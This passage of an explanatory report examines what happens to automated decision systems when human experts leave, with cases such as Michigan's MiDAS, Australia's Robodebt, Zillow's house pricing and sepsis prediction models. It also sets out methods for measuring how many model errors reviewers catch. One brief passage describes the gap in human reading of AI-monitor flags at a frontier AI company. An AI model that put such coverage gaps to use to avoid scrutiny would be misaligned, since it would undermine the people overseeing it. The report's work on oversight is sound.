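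### Probabilities that are too low without experts

Suppose 1,000 cases each have a 30% risk of some event if nobody intervenes. A model predicts 300 events, but experts recognise the danger and prevent half of them. An analyst sees that only 150 events occurred and recalibrates the model's stated risk to 15%. If the experts then leave and nobody else intervenes, the risk returns to 30% while the model still predicts 15%.

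| | Stated risk | Events predicted | Events that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, experts present | 30% | 300 | 150 |
| Recalibrated model, experts present | 15% | 150 | 150 |
| Recalibrated model, experts gone | 15% | 150 | 300 |

The analyst correctly calculated the 15% risk for people whom experts were looking after, but the figure became wrong when the experts left.

The damage is greater if the organisation acts only above a threshold. Suppose it sends extra help to any case with a stated risk above 20%. All 1,000 cases qualified before the recalibration and none do afterwards. While the experts are there, this seems harmless, because they find the cases on their own. Once the experts leave, these cases get neither their help nor the extra help. If the recalibration multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, every case with an untreated risk between 20% and about 38% now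 falls below the threshold.

This problem stays hidden only if the experts act on their own judgement. If they had relied on the alerts, the events would have returned as soon as the recalibration stopped the alerts, and the organisation would have noticed while it still employed the experts.

Once outcomes arrive, the cumulative sum chart described earlier, with the same allowance and limit, would detect an error this large after only about 50 cases. But if each outcome takes a year to arrive, the organisation will make a year's decisions using a risk estimate that is half what it should be. It could avoid this by restoring the original 30% on the day the experts leave, if it kept the old version and knew why the analyst had changed it.

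### Expert judgement hidden in the inputs

Hospital records reflect clinicians' suspicions as well as patients' measurements. A doctor who is worried about a patient may order a lactate test, and a model can learn that patients with such an order are in danger, whatever the result. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, in which a model uses information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. The order was already in the record when the model ran, so a check for leakage won't detect the problem.

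Models can get much of their accuracy from clinicians' own actions. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published results of models that used the full record. Epic's original sepsis model had an AUC of only 0.62 when researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first evidence of treatment planning, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance.

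Excluding the later scores also changes which patients are counted and how far ahead the model has to predict, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the clinicians contributed. The revised sepsis model lost only about 0.02 in a similar comparison, so some models depend on clinicians' actions much less than others.

Yang and colleagues are concerned with hospitals that use a model before clinicians suspect anything, or that take a model from a hospital with different habits. The same reasoning should apply to a hospital whose experienced staff leave, though the studies they cite didn't test this. Suppose experienced nurses request a test for 100 of 1,000 patients. Sepsis is present in 30 of those 100 patients and in 10 of the other 900. A model that relies only on whether the test was requested will give tested patients a 30% risk and the others about 1%. The nurses then leave, and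 the hospital either stops requesting the test or routinely gives it to a random half of patients.

| Testing after the nurses leave | Patients | Cases predicted | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested | 1,000 | 11 | 40 |
| Random half tested: those with a test | 500 | 150 | 20 |
| Random half tested: those without | 500 | 6 | 20 |

If nobody requests the test, the model treats the missing test as a sign of lower risk. With routine testing, the model's predictions are far too high for one half of the patients and too low for the other, although both halves have the same risk. Recalibration could correct the average predicted risk, but whether a test was requested no longer helps identify who is ill.

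A developer can't solve this just by removing test orders from the inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that suspicion also leads staff to take physiological measurements, so a record with many blood pressure readings may reveal that somebody was worried. Outside medicine, the Allegheny screeners who left out doubtful allegations before running the tool were also putting their judgement into its inputs. If their replacements select every allegation a caller mentions, the scores will rise even though the families are no different.

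### MiDAS: fraud findings with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's record and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days (14 for those using paper), MiDAS treated them as having committed intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

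MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" that the agency had written and did not use machine learning. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants hadn't appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
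|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had received too much but hadn't intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing.

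The difference between 85% and 44% is probably due at least partly to differences between the two groups of cases, which the agency gives no sign of having assigned at random. The table doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because it leaves out any cases they dismissed. But suppose that both groups started with 850 false accusations in every 1,000, and that investigators upheld all of the true ones. They would have had to dismiss about 86% of the false accusations to bring the share of false findings down to 44%. That would be an extraordinary catch rate, especially since, according to the court's opinion, staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the computer.

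The records are also unclear about who decided a case. One plaintiff's file showed the word "batch" beside decisions that took seconds and were made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. "Batch" meant that MiDAS had acted automatically, but the agency's witness believed that an examiner had made the decisions.

The strongest evidence of a bad rule comes from the cases in which staff took part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872. According to its interim announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals involved averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each week, including the weeks on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.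 Without the reversals that involved averaging, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted newspaper investigation, describes a third cause, a fault in importing data that often left MiDAS without all the information it needed.

The loss of staff is harder to assess. The agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce, in the year before MiDAS started, and Bridge Michigan says the system essentially replaced them. At the time, the state instead attributed the cuts to lower federal funding after caseloads had halved since 2009, according to Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012), and 179 of the workers were temporary staff it had hired during the recession.

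The agency's choices about review probably mattered more than the number of people it employed. Its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it decide alone. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty too harsh. That reluctance may have let some real fraud through, but it also informally corrected for a process that had no way of assessing intent.

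The bad rules therefore caused most of the harm, and because there was no independent check, they affected tens of thousands of people. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that some lost homes or went bankrupt, and about 3,000 shared a $20 million settlement. Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud decision.

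### Robodebt: a rule that officers had used sparingly

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged people's income, but over longer periods. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and treated any excess as undeclared income.

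Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars from July to December and then claims benefits for six months without working. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives 500 dollars for each of 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have concealed 500 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An expert witness to the later royal commission notes in an Austaxpolicy article that students are particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

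This was arithmetic, with no machine learning. The department had used averaging before, but the role of its compliance officers changed. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, his report as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) says that the department used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigate the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. For 2016–17 it planned 783,000 interventions, nearly 40 times the number it used to investigate.

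Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the royal commission's account of how officers worked before Robodebt. They examined the file, spoke to the person and used legal powers to get information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. In effect, the officers were choosing the cases in which this crude rule did little harm. Robodebt applied the rule automatically unless the person could disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

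Some officers remained, but they may have had little power to correct the results. A worker who contacted a journalist in January 2017 claimed that officers weren't allowed to check the results against evidence that people or employers had already supplied. The department's minister rejected the worker's claims, but the department then introduced a manual check. The commission took this as confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

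One complaint in Glenn's report shows the kind of error a person could still correct. A woman who had worked casually for several employers was told she owed $4,386.09, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. After Glenn's office investigated, a manual reassessment reduced the debt to $507.55.

The department had also tested the scheme under conditions that made it look better than it was. Before the online system opened, officers applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Glenn notes that everyone who responded in this phase spoke to an officer who could listen to explanations and make judgements. The cases were also generally higher-risk, so a discrepancy was more likely to be a real debt. Neither condition held for the online system. The pilot still implied that 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went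 ahead.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He noted that about 20% of people contacted owed nothing, the same share as under the manual process. That comparison is weak evidence of accuracy. Under the manual process, an officer looked for the facts when someone couldn't supply them. The online system kept the averaged figure instead, so a person who gave up counted as a debtor. Later findings also undermined his conclusion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and the royal commission found the scheme flawed from the outset.

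The rule caused the damage because it was inaccurate and unlawful, so bringing officers back to apply it would have achieved little. But it had affected relatively few people while officers decided when to use it. Without their checks, the government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

### Zillow: experts who could no longer change the price

Zillow, an American property website, used a machine-learning algorithm to estimate what houses would sell for. It bought houses based on those estimates, repaired them and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close this business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive.

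The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow, which had been buying fewer houses than it wanted, had raised its offers and limited its pricing experts' ability to change the algorithm's prices. The experts were still at the company, but if an expert can see that an offer is too high and can't lower it, the catch rate is zero, the same as if the expert had resigned.

Zillow's management blamed the market, saying that prices had been much harder to forecast than expected. This was probably part of the cause, because house prices had risen very quickly and then slowed, and a model trained on the rise would tend to bid too much. But Opendoor, a larger competitor, had no comparable write-down that quarter, so Zillow's own decisions must have mattered too. Raising offers to win more houses would have reduced its margins even if every estimate had been right.

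The limits on the experts may well have made the losses worse, but nobody outside Zillow can say by how much. Working that out would require a list of the prices the experts wanted to change and the prices those houses later sold for.

### Replaced by AI, then hired back

Two companies reversed decisions to replace customer service staff with AI in 2025. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 agents. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Either satisfaction and repeat enquiries had worsened since the announcement, or those measures had never captured the kind of quality he was worried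 about.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It said the system had reduced the number of calls staff had to handle. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that team leaders had to answer phones. In August the bank admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary and offered the staff their positions back.

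Both companies used modern language or speech systems, which rely on machine learning. But the bank seems to have misjudged how much work remained, and neither company published error rates from before and after the change. Rehiring strongly suggests that managers regretted a decision, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI made errors the former staff would have caught.

### The missing measurements of calibration

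None of these cases shows what happens to calibration when experts leave. MiDAS and Robodebt didn't produce probabilities, so their calibration couldn't be measured. Zillow's estimates could be compared with sale prices, but the company changed its offers and its experts' role while the market was changing. The sepsis studies come closest to testing the effect of clinicians' judgement hidden in the inputs, but their main results concern ranking, and the clinicians were still at work.

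The recalibration example is therefore only arithmetic, and nobody knows how often it happens in practice. Measuring that would require a model that stayed the same, its stated probabilities, and independently recorded outcomes from before and after the experts left. It would also require a comparable workplace where the experts stayed, because a change in the cases could produce the same result. Such measurements seem to be extremely rare, if anyone has published one.

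## How can an organisation measure what its experts contribute?

An organisation can measure how many of a model's errors its experts catch only while those experts are still there to catch them. Asking the experts how many they catch isn't enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed the faults. Override logs aren't enough either, because they leave out the errors that experts missed, which the organisation also has to find.

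### Reviewing accepted outputs at random

Suppose experts handle 10,200 outputs in a year. They override 700, and follow-up confirms that 600 of these overrides corrected real errors, while the other 100 changed outputs that were right. The experts accept the remaining 9,500. The organisation draws 400 of those at random and gives them to a reviewer who judges each case before seeing what the model or the first expert decided. The reviewer finds 16 wrong outputs, so

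uncaught errors = 9,500 × 16/400 = 380,

catch rate = 600/(600 + 380) = 61%.

The same figures show that the experts reduced the number of wrong decisions from 980, with the model alone, to 480. Those 480 were the 380 model errors the experts missed and the 100 correct outputs they changed to wrong ones.

The estimate is much less certain if the reviewer checks only 100 outputs and finds the same share wrong.

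| Accepted outputs reviewed | Found wrong | Uncaught errors (95% interval) | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 380 (235 to 610) | 61% (50% to 72%) |
| 100 | 4 | 380 (150 to 935) | 61% (39% to 80%) |

Even if all 100 outputs were right, about 3% of the accepted outputs could still be wrong, which would be 285 errors.

These intervals assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, about 4 of the 16 recorded errors would actually be correct outputs, and the true catch rate would be 68%. A second reviewer can check the 16 with fairly little work. Errors that the first reviewer missed are harder to find, because someone has to reread some of the other 384 cases.

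The reviewer should also check how each case ended, since this can reveal informal corrections. If staff had repaired 6 of the 16 errors after accepting the output, the catch rate would be 76%. The organisation would also learn that about 140 corrections a year are missing from its log.

Random review is a slow way to detect a fall in the catch rate. If the rate fell from 61% to 41% while the model stayed the same, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would rise from 4% to about 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the organisation would have to review about 1,900 accepted outputs from before the fall and 1,900 from after it.

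Random sampling also works poorly when errors are very rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Reading only flagged transcripts can't show what the monitors miss. But if one in 100,000 unflagged transcripts contained something serious, a random sample of 400 of them would almost certainly not include it.

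### Inserting known errors

An organisation can instead deliberately put errors into the work and count how many its experts catch. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified version and changing one thing in it.

If experts catch 30 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60% (95% interval 46% to 72%), about as precise as the result from 400 reviews. Detecting the fall from 61% to 41% would take about 100 inserted errors in each period. The organisation can also use each method to check the other. Dividing the 600 confirmed catches by 0.60 gives 1,000 real errors, of which 400 were uncaught, close to the 380 from random review. If experts caught 45 of the 50 inserted errors instead, those errors would probably be easier to spot than the model's own.

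Airports have used this method, called *threat image projection*, the longest. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the software immediately shows that it was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software was set to add an image to 2.9% of bags. In the first half-year, a screener's score needed 93 events to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the last half-year it needed 189, because average scores had risen and most screeners were close to the maximum.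 They may have improved or simply learnt to recognise the images.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of these items in 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for the fictional images. Screeners with higher image scores did better in these tests, and their odds of passing were nearly 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in score. Inserted errors can therefore help compare people or track changes, but they may overstate the share of real errors that people catch.

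The airport's machines didn't detect explosives automatically, so its screeners weren't correcting a machine. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan for a test closer to correcting a machine at the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which screeners would judge alarms from an automated explosives detector.

An organisation may not use the scores it collects. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had incomplete results from its airports for every year from 2009 to 2014. After analysing several months of data in 2017, the TSA concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant but were little help in designing their training.

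Inserting errors also changes the behaviour being measured. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and inserting targets makes them less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters and added trials, most of which contained one of the two. In the ordinary trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A hospital that inserted only missed lung nodules might make its radiologists better at finding nodules and learn little about how often they catch missed fractures.

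### Deceiving staff and endangering patients

A false sepsis alert could lead to needless antibiotics, and hiding a real alert to see whether a nurse notices could kill the patient. A hospital should therefore never alter the system's output for a current patient.

Airports avoid most of this danger because the threat exists only in the image and the screener inspects the real bag afterwards. A radiology department could add an old scan with a wrong AI reading to the day's list under a fictitious name. The software would have to withdraw the scan as soon as the radiologist decided, before anyone could act on the report. This wouldn't work for a nurse who responds to alerts at the bedside, so a hospital would need a simulation.

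Staff may also mistake a real problem for a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as fictional images may assume a bag is safe once the software says it contains no fictional item. Occasional tests with real objects help at airports, but hospitals have no obvious equivalent.

The deception is easier to justify if staff know that some cases are tests and have agreed to it. The screeners at the European airport knew about the tests. Some airports reward or penalise people for their scores, which is hard to defend when the scores come from few events. If someone catches 12 of 20 inserted errors, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 39% to 78%. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

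With these limits, inserting errors seems justified for work such as reading scans or documents, because people are also at risk when an organisation doesn't know that its team misses most of a model's errors.

### Recording the expert's judgement first

If experts record their own answer before the model's appears, the organisation can see which errors they would have caught and which decisions they change afterwards. Part of a German breast-screening programme works this way. When a radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women at 12 sites. Some of the team worked for Vara, which makes the software.

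Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read the mammograms with an alert, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI had put in neither category.

The programme also shows what radiologists added to the AI. The AI tagged 154,891 of the mammograms in this group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them (1.3 per 10,000). But they could see the tag before reading, so their judgements weren't independent of it. In the control group, where the AI ran without radiologists seeing its results, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it would have tagged as normal (2.3 per 10,000).

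Radiologists may have looked less carefully when they saw the tag. However, they chose whether to use the software for each examination, and may have used it more often for easy cases. The numbers are small, and neither figure includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

An organisation can make a similar comparison from old records before it installs a model. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* applied an AI system to 249,402 Danish screenings that radiologists had already read. The AI was set to match the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each scan, and the two found almost the same number of cancers (1,292 and 1,291). But the AI found more of the cancers that came to light between screenings (126, compared with the first readers' 39) and fewer of those that screening had detected.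 The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because screening detected a cancer only if radiologists had recalled the woman.

With a language model, the software should also keep the expert's answer out of the prompt. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 model configurations on 61 published cases. Before the models received a clinician's reasoning, 65.8% of their answers shared at least three possible diagnoses with the clinician's list. Afterwards 93.5% did, although the models had instructions to do their own analysis. A hospital that included the doctor's answer in the prompt could easily mistake the model's repetition of that answer for independent agreement.

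Besides taking extra time, judging first may tempt experts to rush, since they know that the model's answer will follow.

### Periods without the model

An organisation can also hide the model's output from its experts for a time while still recording it. Suppose the experts judge 1,000 cases this way, the model is wrong in 96, and the experts are right in 70 of those. They could have caught 73% of the model's errors. If they catch 61% when they see the output, the 12-point gap suggests that they are deferring to the model. With only 96 errors, the 73% is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the organisation would need several such periods to be sure of the gap.

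The days without the model should be random, or at least set automatically as in the Polish colonoscopy study, because experts who choose when to work that way may choose easy cases. Experts may also be unusually careful when they know they are working without it.

The main drawback of having experts work without the AI is that they lose its help. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. If that is right, screening 1,000 women without the AI would leave about one more cancer undetected at that screening. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, recommends scheduled unaided practice and periodic tests with deliberately inserted faults. Using stored cases for both avoids the risk to patients, though people may behave differently in a test.

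### Reasons for overrides

Having experts choose a reason for each override from a short list helps to separate the 600 real corrections in the worked example from the other 100 overrides. Four reasons may be enough: the model lacked information, the model misread the information, the prediction was right but something else mattered more, or the expert was unsure. Choosing one takes a few seconds. Someone then has to check a sample of the overrides, look for patterns and tell the person who reported the problem what happened. In Allegheny, workers who seldom received a useful reply came to see no point in giving feedback.

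*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar division of work for AI-supported reading of head scans. Staff report discrepancies immediately, and someone looks across cases for recurring errors that might call for retraining the model or changing the workflow.

Asking experts for a reason code when they override the AI can also discourage overrides. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated diagnostic tool for psychologists, deliberately lets users accept the AI's answer with one click but requires an extra confirmation to override it. A log from such a tool would probably understate disagreement. An organisation could reduce this bias by also asking for a reason after a random share of acceptances.

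### Cases to keep after the experts leave

Before experienced staff leave, an organisation can save a set of cases with the original inputs, the model's outputs, and the staff's judgements and reasons. It can then test new staff and new models on the same cases.

If the set of cases contains only errors that the old experts caught, they will score 100% on it, and a successor who misses any will look worse. The set should also include errors the old experts missed, such as the 16 from the random review. It also needs correct outputs, to show whether newcomers reject too many of them. Where outcomes are known, they should take precedence over the experts' opinions.

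Storing cases costs little, but experts need time to explain their decisions. The stored set will also become dated, and staff or developers may learn its answers. Good results on stored cases don't guarantee good results in use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but a trial run at 12 sites revealed a change in the data that required a new threshold. The organisation therefore has to add new cases to the old ones, as developers do when they check an automated judge for drift.

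### What a small organisation can afford

A small clinic can do most of this without special software. The times below assume five minutes for each review.

| Method | A version for a small organisation |
|---|---|
| Random review | 100 accepted outputs each quarter, about eight hours' work |
| Inserted errors | Ten altered old cases each month, outside live work |
| Judgement first | One case in ten, written down before opening the model's answer |
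| Periods without the model | Practice on stored cases |
| Override reasons | Four codes and a monthly reply |
| Saved cases | Every error that a review uncovers, plus some correct outputs |

If the clinic can do only two of these, random review and saved cases are probably best. Over a year, the quarterly reviews add up to the 400 in the worked example, provided nothing important changes in between. The clinic needs an independent reviewer, which it could perhaps arrange by exchanging cases with another clinic where privacy rules allow it.

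When staff change, the organisation should test newcomers on the saved cases and review more of the AI outputs they accept. If a particularly good reviewer leaves, it should also check the remaining staff, who may have relied on that person's advice.

An organisation needs to estimate both the error rate and the catch rate again for each new version of the model, because the new errors may be harder to see and people may check the model less. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites several studies in which people followed an automated system more often when its alarms were more likely to be right. An improved model can therefore have a lower catch rate even if its users are as skilled as before.

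When workload rises, the organisation should compare catch rates in busy and quiet periods, and check whether reviewers still have enough time for each case. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time. Yet according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, so a hospital or bank would have to measure its own reviewers to find a suitable limit.
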